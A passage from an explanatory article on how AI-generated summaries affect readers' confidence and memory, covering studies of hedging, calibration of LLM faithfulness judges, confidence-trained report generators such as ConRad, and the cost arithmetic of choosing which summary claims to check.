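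Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They agreed with the model 82% of the time, and when they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one. Having the source helps someone reading a summary, because a hedge can prompt them to check the passage that resolves the doubt.

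### More accurate and more overconfident

Seeing a model's answer can improve people's judgement and still leave them too sure of it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked people yes-or-no questions that required reasoning. Participants answered, stated how likely they were to be right, and could then revise both. Before revising, some saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, others also saw the model's stated confidence, and a control group saw neither.

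Seeing a model's answer, with or without its confidence, raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points but raised their confidence by more. They were already about four points overconfident before seeing the answer. The table shows how much their overconfidence grew, with separate figures for the questions on which they had been less sure.

| What participants saw | Rise in overconfidence, all questions | Rise in accuracy, less sure | Rise in overconfidence, less sure |
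|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 4.2 points | 8.6 | 7.0 |
| Answer and stated confidence | 7.6 points | 11.9 | 14.1 |

People's overconfidence roughly doubled when they saw the model's answer alone and nearly tripled when they also saw its confidence. The models were also overconfident, which helps explain why showing their confidence ratings did harm. Answers that a model rated between 80% and 90% made people more overconfident without making them more accurate. Better-calibrated ratings might have helped, but the experiment didn't test any.

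Whether greater accuracy is worth the overconfidence that comes with it depends on what people do with the answer. If they only have to say yes or no, the added accuracy helps them. Sun and colleagues use an economic model to show that if people also decide how much to stake on being right, overconfidence can do more harm than the extra accuracy does good. For example, a summary might help a patient understand an X-ray report but still leave them worse off if the added confidence led them to skip a follow-up scan.

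### Summaries that change what people remember

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested whether seeing an event firsthand protects people from believing errors in a summary of it. Participants watched an animated clip of a red car hitting a pedestrian. The car approached a stop sign in one version and a yield (give way) sign in the other. One or two days later, participants read a summary of the clip, adapted from one that ChatGPT had written. The researchers had edited some copies to name the wrong sign.

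Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary correctly recalled the sign in the clip, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. Participants had two options, so guessing would have given 50%. With 328 people divided about equally between the two texts, 44.8% is not reliably different from 50%, although SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) calls it "worse than a coin toss". Many readers of the misleading summary may have adopted the wrong sign, or the conflict between the summary and the clip may have left most of them guessing. The accurate summaries also named the sign, which could have refreshed people's memories, so the 39-point gap probably reflects both this help and the harm from the misleading summaries.

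The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. A Russian account, Khusainov's *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (2026), gives the results for the misleading version. Of the readers who thought it came from AI, 46.3% recalled the sign correctly, compared with 43.4% of those who thought a person wrote it. This difference was not significant, nor were the effects of trust in AI or frequent chatbot use. Neuroscience News's conclusion that the label offered "zero cognitive defense" is too strong, because with about 80 readers in each group, the label could have improved recall by as much as 18 points or reduced it by as much as 12.

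The researchers in this experiment planted a definite false detail. The results show how such a detail can affect memory, but not how often models' own mistakes have this effect, or whether losing a hedge is as harmful. A version saying that the car "appeared to approach a yield sign" would have been a useful comparison. The researchers separately asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to summarise the clips, and 19 of the 20 summaries omitted the collision, but the researchers did not test how that omission would affect a witness's memory.

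Misleading summaries may also weaken memories of what was true. In an experiment described by PsyPost, people read an article and then either read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. Both the summaries and the chatbots came in honest versions and versions that mixed in false points. The researcher Pataranutaporn told Deccan Herald that people given the misleading versions recalled less of the real information and were less confident in what they did recall.

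People do not necessarily learn less from AI summaries. Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) found in *Generating the Past* that people who read AI summaries of historical events scored higher on knowledge tests than people who read expert blog posts or Wikipedia articles, even when the summaries were politically biased. A clear summary helps people remember its content, which is harmful when that content is wrong.

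Going back to the evidence seems to protect readers from false details. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report. False details in the report impaired their memory and influenced their view of the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Looking for errors or watching the body-camera footage largely reduced these effects. Busy readers may not do either unless prompted, and even doctors miss some errors in drafts they are supposed to correct.

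### How readers respond to hedges

If firm wording makes people too confident, hedging may help. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) describes early evidence from Kim and colleagues (2024) that first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's overreliance on a model and improved their judgements about the correct answer.

How much people rely on an answer depends heavily on the phrase used to express confidence in it. *Relying on the Unreliable* measured this in a simulated trivia task that used set phrases instead of real model answers.

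| Opening of the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little, but the contrast between the top and bottom rows is clear. If a model is right 40% of the time when it writes "I'm not sure, maybe", people who ignore all such answers because of the hedge also lose the correct ones. People relied on "pretty confident" far more often than "pretty sure", although the two phrases mean nearly the same thing.

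Readers understand a hedge as a range of probabilities rather than a single number. Terranova and colleagues raise this objection to software that converts "likely" to 0.7. They asked about ten people in each of seven languages to give the lowest and highest confidence that an AI's wording conveyed. The average English range ran from 39% to 61%, and some people's ranges for the same phrase did not overlap. One reader may therefore take "likely" to mean slightly better than even while another takes it to mean almost certain.

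Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher figures for phrases meant to convey low certainty, and Japanese speakers gave lower figures for phrases meant to convey high certainty. Differences between readers may not fully explain this, because GPT-5 mini generated the phrases in each language, and the weak hedges it wrote may have been firmer in Italian than in English. Either way, a translated summary that keeps its source's hedges could still give readers a different impression of the evidence.

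These experiments mostly concern a model's uncertainty about its own answer, not uncertainty in the evidence. A reader who takes "may represent pneumonia" as a warning about the model could distrust a summary that faithfully repeats the source's hedge. None of these studies tested whether people can tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart.

#### Highlighting doubtful text, or hiding it

Software can also mark doubtful passages visually. Do and Geyer showed 148 people AI-generated answers containing details that human annotators had already marked as true or false. They compared an unmarked answer with four alternatives:

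- highlighting the doubtful details
- highlighting the reliable ones
- replacing the doubtful details with "[..]"
- making them vaguer, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s"

Readers trusted the versions with incorrect details removed or made vague more than the other versions, and thought the answers were just as good. Some of that extra trust was deserved, because these versions had fewer errors. But a working system would have to identify the errors itself, and it would sometimes remove true details.

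Hiding doubtful content in a summary of uncertain evidence could do more harm than good. A system that removed "possible pneumonia" because the diagnosis was uncertain would hide the radiologist's main concern. Vague wording can also hide a problem. In the earlier example of an unclear drug note, "the dose increased from Monday" is true whether the new dose is 100 mg or 150 mg, but a doctor reading it wouldn't know that someone needs to check. Higher trust alone is therefore a poor reason to prefer one display over another.

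### Trust, influence and checking

Readers can also be sceptical of a summary and still be influenced by it. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants who saw AI summaries alongside user reviews ranked the summaries below the reviews and said they would side with the reviews if the two conflicted. Yet the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it so, and it influenced some who had marked it as unhelpful. A warning meant to make readers more sceptical may do little for people who are already sceptical and don't notice the influence.

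AI summaries can have a large effect on decisions. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes an experiment in which people said they would buy a product 83.7% of the time after reading a positive AI summary of its reviews, compared with 52.3% after reading the original reviews. The researchers concluded that even subtle changes in framing can distort such choices. People don't always buy what they say they would, so actual sales might change less.

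In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), labels identifying text as AI-generated led readers to discount accurate information along with fabrications. Showing readers how much evidence supported the text helped them tell the two apart when the signals were correct, but a technical audit found that misconceptions can also have plenty of supporting evidence. In an earlier experiment cited by *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe the false claims those images illustrated, but also more sceptical of true claims with labelled images and more receptive to false claims with unlabelled images made by humans.

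More detailed notices may encourage readers to check sources. *Unspectacular Feed* also cites a study of news disclosures that explained how a publisher used AI, who oversaw it and who was accountable. Readers checked sources more often but reported less trust and were less willing to subscribe, even though they said they preferred the detail. A publisher that judged these notices by trust or subscriptions would probably drop them despite the increase in checking.

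## Marking doubt and choosing what to check

A reader who has the source can check a summary against it instead of judging the summary by its wording. This takes time, so someone has to choose which claims to check. A model's confidence scores can help with that choice, but only after people have tested them on the same kind of document, because scores that are reliable on one kind can be badly wrong on another.

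### Checking a summary claim by claim

Take the earlier X-ray report, "Opacity may represent pneumonia; atelectasis cannot be excluded. Small left pleural effusion." Suppose the patient's file also contains an ultrasound report from the next day that reads "No pleural effusion", and a model summarises the file as "Pneumonia with a small left pleural effusion". The check has six steps:

1. Split the summary into claims. There are two here, pneumonia and a small left effusion.
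2. Link each claim to the passage it rests on. A claim with no passage is unsupported.
3. Compare the content, including names, numbers, dates and conditions. Both claims match their passages.
4. Compare the certainty. "May represent pneumonia" has become "pneumonia", which is too firm.
5. Look for passages elsewhere that contradict the claim. The ultrasound report contradicts the effusion.
6. List what the source says that the summary omits. Atelectasis is missing.

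A corrected summary would read "Possible pneumonia, atelectasis not excluded. An X-ray showed a small left pleural effusion, but an ultrasound the next day found none." The last two steps are slow because they require reading the rest of the file, so a hurried reader is likely to skip them.

Splitting a summary into claims can change wording that the later steps need. If the splitting software changes "pneumonia" to "possible pneumonia", the claim will pass a check that the original summary should fail. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore copies claims word for word. The splitting instructions in *CREDENCE* (2026) require each claim to keep its reporting verb, such as "alleged" or "suggested", but they also split "A because B" into "A" and "B". The summary "deaths fell because patients took the drug" would then pass if deaths fell and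 patients took the drug, even if the source did not link the two. *LOOMSUM* (2026) avoids this by keeping linked statements in one claim, along with any negation, attribution or hedge.

Checking whether a summary is faithful should involve only the source document. In its comparison of fact-checking methods, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) checked every claim against both the source and web pages. Under that approach, a summary could pass even if it added a correct diagnosis the radiologist never made.

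A second model can do a first pass at every step, but some passes deserve more trust than others. A person can easily check the splitting and linking. Models are good at spotting contradictions when they compare one claim with one document at a time, as the ConflictScore tests showed. Comparing certainty is harder, since even the judge that Belem and colleagues validated agreed only moderately with the average reader. A model can list omissions, but a person has to decide which ones matter.

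Many automatic checks cover only part of this procedure. *Faithful by Design* (2026) had three models write 1,800 summaries of 200 clinical trials for different audiences, then used a separate small model to compare each sentence with the trial record. A summary's score was the share of its sentences that the small model rated more than 50% likely to be supported by the record. The score alone doesn't show which sentences failed or what the summary left out.

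### How far to trust an automatic judge

In recent tests, models that judge whether a text is faithful to its source were wrong nearly one time in five. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) tested ten models on 2,700 texts with their sources, including news summaries, material from meetings and answers based on documents. Each model gave a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of faithful texts that the judge passes and the percentage of unfaithful texts that it catches, so guessing scores 50%. The calibration error is a version of expected calibration error (ECE) in which each bin holds the same number of verdicts.

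| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Calibration error, plain instructions | Calibration error, added instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.9% | 9.1% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% | 12.7% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 13.1% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.7% | 17.7% | 13.5% |

(The accuracy figures are for the plain instructions.)

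The newer judges were hardly more accurate than GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and none in the table was better calibrated under the plain instructions. The added instructions included a warning that the judge had been "consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and a request to argue for both verdicts before choosing. When Hsiao tested the two parts separately, the warning produced almost all the improvement in calibration. The warning is easy to add, but its wording is the same for every model whether or not it is true, so it could make an already overcautious judge worse.

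Judges with the same balanced accuracy can make opposite mistakes. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, with decision models, which only choose between fixed labels and give each a probability. One task used 2,675 summaries and other texts based on supplied documents. Of these texts, 943 contained unsupported or contradictory content.

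| Judge | Faulty texts missed | Sound texts flagged | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% | $10.97 |
| Jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% | $0.22 |
| Perplexity Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% | $0.09 |

GPT-6 Sol missed only about 56 of the 943 faulty texts, but about a third of its warnings were false alarms. More than nine in ten of Perplexity Decider's warnings were correct, but it missed almost 300 faulty texts. A hospital would probably prefer GPT-6 Sol, and a newsletter would probably prefer Perplexity Decider. Across all the tasks in the study, the GPT-6 models were more overconfident than the decision models, whose confidence separated their right verdicts from their wrong ones only moderately well. Liu and colleagues conclude that decision models need validation before use. Jev also missed 49% of the contradictions that researchers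 had inserted into single documents, so a judge that checks a summary against its source well may still miss contradictions within the source.

Models also err in different directions. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (2025) reports that models generally overestimate how faithful a summary is, whereas GPT-6 Sol found fault too often. A judge's size affects its accuracy on individual sentences. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), one person marked 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing the models' verdicts. Qwen3 32B disagreed with that person on 10% to 14% of the sentences, depending on the collection, and Llama 3.1 8B on up to 28.6%. Some disagreements may have been the person's mistakes.

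Judges may also do worse outside English. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, a large Qwen3 model had an average balanced accuracy of 70.1% on news summaries in eight other languages. The average rose to 74.9% when the model scored a checklist of questions and a small program, trained on English examples, combined the scores. The checklist made the results worse for Burmese, so a higher average doesn't guarantee better results in the language a reader needs.

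People can correct a judge's scores afterwards if they have marked examples. *Calibrating Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Summarization* groups summaries with similar content and adjusts each group's scores separately, because a judge may score medical text too high and news too low. In most of its tests, another model supplied the "right" score. In the one test that used people's ratings of faithfulness, the correction reduced ECE from 0.017 to 0.007 but raised the Brier score from 0.052 to 0.060. The scores became more accurate on average, but the typical error on a single summary grew slightly. These ECE figures can't be compared with Hsiao's, because the scores measured how faithful a summary was instead of predicting a yes-or-no verdict.

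### Training a model to report its confidence honestly

Another approach is to train the summariser itself to give better confidence figures. As *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out, ordinary reinforcement learning rewards right answers whatever the model's confidence, so nothing discourages a confident error. One remedy is a reward that also depends on the stated confidence p. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this one, where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

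reward = a − (p − a)²

The second term is the Brier penalty. If the answer has a true chance q of being right, the average reward works out as:

average reward = q² − (p − q)²

Any gap between p and q lowers the model's average reward, so the model can't gain by overstating or understating its confidence. If q is 0.7, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, stating 95% earns about 0.43 and stating 50% earns 0.45. A scoring rule is called strictly proper when only the honest figure earns the highest average reward.

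The squaring is needed because, if the penalty were just the distance between p and a, the average reward at q = 0.7 would be 0.4p, and the model would do best by always reporting 100%. The first term, a, is needed too. Without it, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer certain to be wrong and rating it 0%. With it, a model that reports p = q receives q² on average, so its reward is higher when its answer is more likely to be right.

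#### Confidence scores for X-ray reports

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, applied this idea to longer medical text. Their method, ConRad, trains a small model called MedGemma, which writes reports from chest X-ray images, to rate its confidence from 0 to 10. It uses a logarithmic rule, shown here without its scaling factor:

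reward = s × ln p + (1 − s) × ln(1 − p)

s is 1 if the radiologist's own report supports the sentence and 0 if not. This rule is also strictly proper, but it penalises extreme confidence more than the Brier penalty does. A wrong sentence rated 90% loses 2.3 points and one rated 99% loses 4.6, whereas the Brier penalties are 0.81 and 0.98. The training changes only how the model chooses its confidence ratings, so the model can't improve its score by writing safer reports.

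In one version the model rates each sentence, and in the other it gives one rating for the whole report.

| | Before ConRad | After ConRad |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, whole reports | 0.642 | 0.106 |
| Correlation with report quality | 0.136 | 0.431 |
| ECE, sentences | 0.438 | 0.239 |
| AUROC, sentences | 0.558 | 0.633 |

ConRad reduced the sentence-level ECE by more than 40%, but its confidence was much better calibrated for whole reports than for individual sentences. Report-level calibration is less useful to a doctor deciding which sentence to check. A low report-level ECE is also easier to achieve than it looks, because the quality scores averaged only about 0.25 out of 1 and a model that rated every report near that figure would have a low ECE without distinguishing good reports from bad ones. The improved correlation is therefore better evidence that training taught the model something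 about individual reports.

Even after training, the sentence scores were far from safe to rely on. Before training, the model gave its top rating to 1,379 sentences, and the radiologists' reports supported 45% of them, barely more than the 42% for all sentences. After training, it gave the top rating to 53 sentences, of which 64% had support. A doctor who didn't check those 53 would miss about 19 unsupported statements. Deleting the low-rated sentences would not be a solution either, because many were correct. Keeping only the top-rated sentences lowered the quality score from 0.262 to 0.097. Bani-Harouni and colleagues recommend flagging doubtful sentences for review instead.

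The ConRad study also had three raters score 50 reports. The trained model's ratings matched these scores better than the untrained model's, but its correlation with them was only 0.268. Another model marked the training examples by comparing reports, and any faults in its marking would carry over into the confidence scores. ConRad writes reports from images, so its figures may not apply to models that summarise text.

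When training a summariser, the definition of a correct summary would matter more than the scoring rule. The model needs examples in which a summary that states "pneumonia" as fact is marked wrong because the report said only that the patient "may" have it. Without them, it could learn how confident to be in a diagnosis, but not how confident to be that its summary matches the report.

### Matching the words to the confidence

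Two methods from 2026 adjust a model's hedges as well as its numerical confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* first trains a model to give each sentence a confidence that matches how consistently it gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly. Answers with a close match earn extra reward if the model also predicted how good the match would be. A second model then rewrites the text with hedges that fit the numbers. On the cMFG* scale, where 1 is a perfect match between wording and internal confidence, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.82 and Qwen3 8B from 0.54 to 0.83. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to help them.

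In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) edit the model's answer without changing the model. They estimate the model's confidence, for instance from the agreement among 20 samples, and correct the estimate using answers already marked right or wrong. They then look up phrases usually interpreted as roughly that level of confidence, and have another model work one into the answer. For each phrase, their list records the average interpretation and how much interpretations vary, which partly addresses the objection that "likely" means different things to different people. However, the interpretations came from three small language models, which the researchers checked against human ratings. When confidence was first estimated from agreement among samples, the method reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59%, depending on the set of questions.

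Neither study tested its method on summaries. Yeh and colleagues used short-answer and multiple-choice questions, including one set that asked about a supplied passage, and the other study used questions, maths problems and similar tasks. Both methods start from the model's own confidence. All 20 samples agreed on the unclear dose in the earlier drug note, so either method could leave it stated firmly. Yeh and colleagues warn that better self-assessment does not replace verification.

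### Is this claim worth a minute?

Suppose checking a claim takes one minute, always finds any error, and saves the 60 minutes that a missed error would cost later. If a claim has a chance e of being wrong, skipping it costs 60 × e minutes on average. Checking is therefore worthwhile when:

e > 1/60, or about 1.7%

Ratings that discriminate well between right and wrong claims help a reader choose which to check first, but the reader needs well-calibrated ratings to decide when to stop. Suppose checking a claim takes one minute and missing an error wastes an hour. If a model rates a claim 99% certain and the rating is accurate, skipping the check loses 0.6 minutes on average, so the reader saves time by skipping it. But if only 90% of claims with that rating are right, each skipped check loses an average of six minutes. Over 100 such claims, the reader saves 100 minutes of checking and loses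 600 to errors, even though these may still be the most reliable claims on the page.

The threshold depends on how much time an error would waste. It falls to 1 in 600 for a wrong dose that would waste ten hours and rises to 1 in 2 for a wrong date that would waste two minutes. If a check finds only 80% of errors, the original threshold rises from 1 in 60 to 1 in 48. Some fact-checking software already applies a similar rule. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* describes a method that labels claims directly, without looking for evidence, when its confidence exceeds 99.5%. Under the assumptions above, skipping the search makes sense if the confidence is accurate and a missed error wastes less time than 200 checks would take.

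The same arithmetic applies to automatic judges. In the test of GPT-6 Sol, about 4.3% of the texts that the judge passed were faulty. With a cost ratio of 1 to 60, a reader should check those texts too, so the judge would save no work. But about a third of all the texts in that test were faulty. If only 5% had been faulty and the judge's error rates had stayed the same, just 0.4% of the texts it passed would have been faulty, and the reader could have skipped them. Whether the judge saves time therefore depends on how often the summariser makes mistakes, and a hospital or law firm can't learn that from the judge's published accuracy.

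#### Testing the scores on local documents

How well confidence scores match accuracy can also depend on the material. The pipeline in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* scores claims one by one. With GPT-4o, its expected calibration error was 0.006 on ordinary trivia and 0.412 on questions built around common misconceptions. An office that had tested it only on trivia would not have found the larger error.

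Correcting confidence scores with examples from another kind of task is risky. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, had eight small models judge answers in eight kinds of task, then fitted a correction on one kind and applied it to another. A standard two-number correction made the scores worse in 34% of cases. When they fitted it to just 16 marked answers from the new task, it made them worse in 12% of cases, and a simpler one-number correction did so in 9%. Even when fitted on another task, the simpler correction made scores worse in only 13% of cases, so some of the advantage comes from its simplicity. The scores were still not good after fitting to 16 examples, as the average ECE fell only from 0.393 to 0.254. Summaries were one of the eight tasks, and the researchers marked them mainly by word overlap with a reference, which is a crude measure of whether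 a summary is right.

Some claims from each new set of documents have to be marked as right or wrong, as Afrin and Shihab show with a short proof. Suppose a model gives every claim in a new set the same score, and either 25% or 75% of the claims are right. The documents and scores look identical in both cases, so any correction made without marked examples must produce the same accuracy estimate in both. That estimate will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

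Checking claims can show that confidence scores are too high much sooner than it can show that they are accurate. If claims rated 99% likely to be correct are right only 90% of the time, a reader who checks 30 of them has a 96% chance of finding at least one error. One error in 30 doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, but it is a reason to keep checking. To be reasonably sure that the error rate is below 1 in 60, a reader would need to check about 180 such claims and find no errors. At a minute each, that would take three hours, which is worthwhile for a hospital that produces thousands of summaries but not for someone with a single contract to read.

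The test should use the summaries that staff will see, and count a lost hedge as an error if it would matter to them. Once staff begin skipping claims, they should still check a random sample of them, as lawyers do with documents their software has rejected, and repeat the full test when the model or the type of document changes. They also need to read some sources in full to catch omissions.
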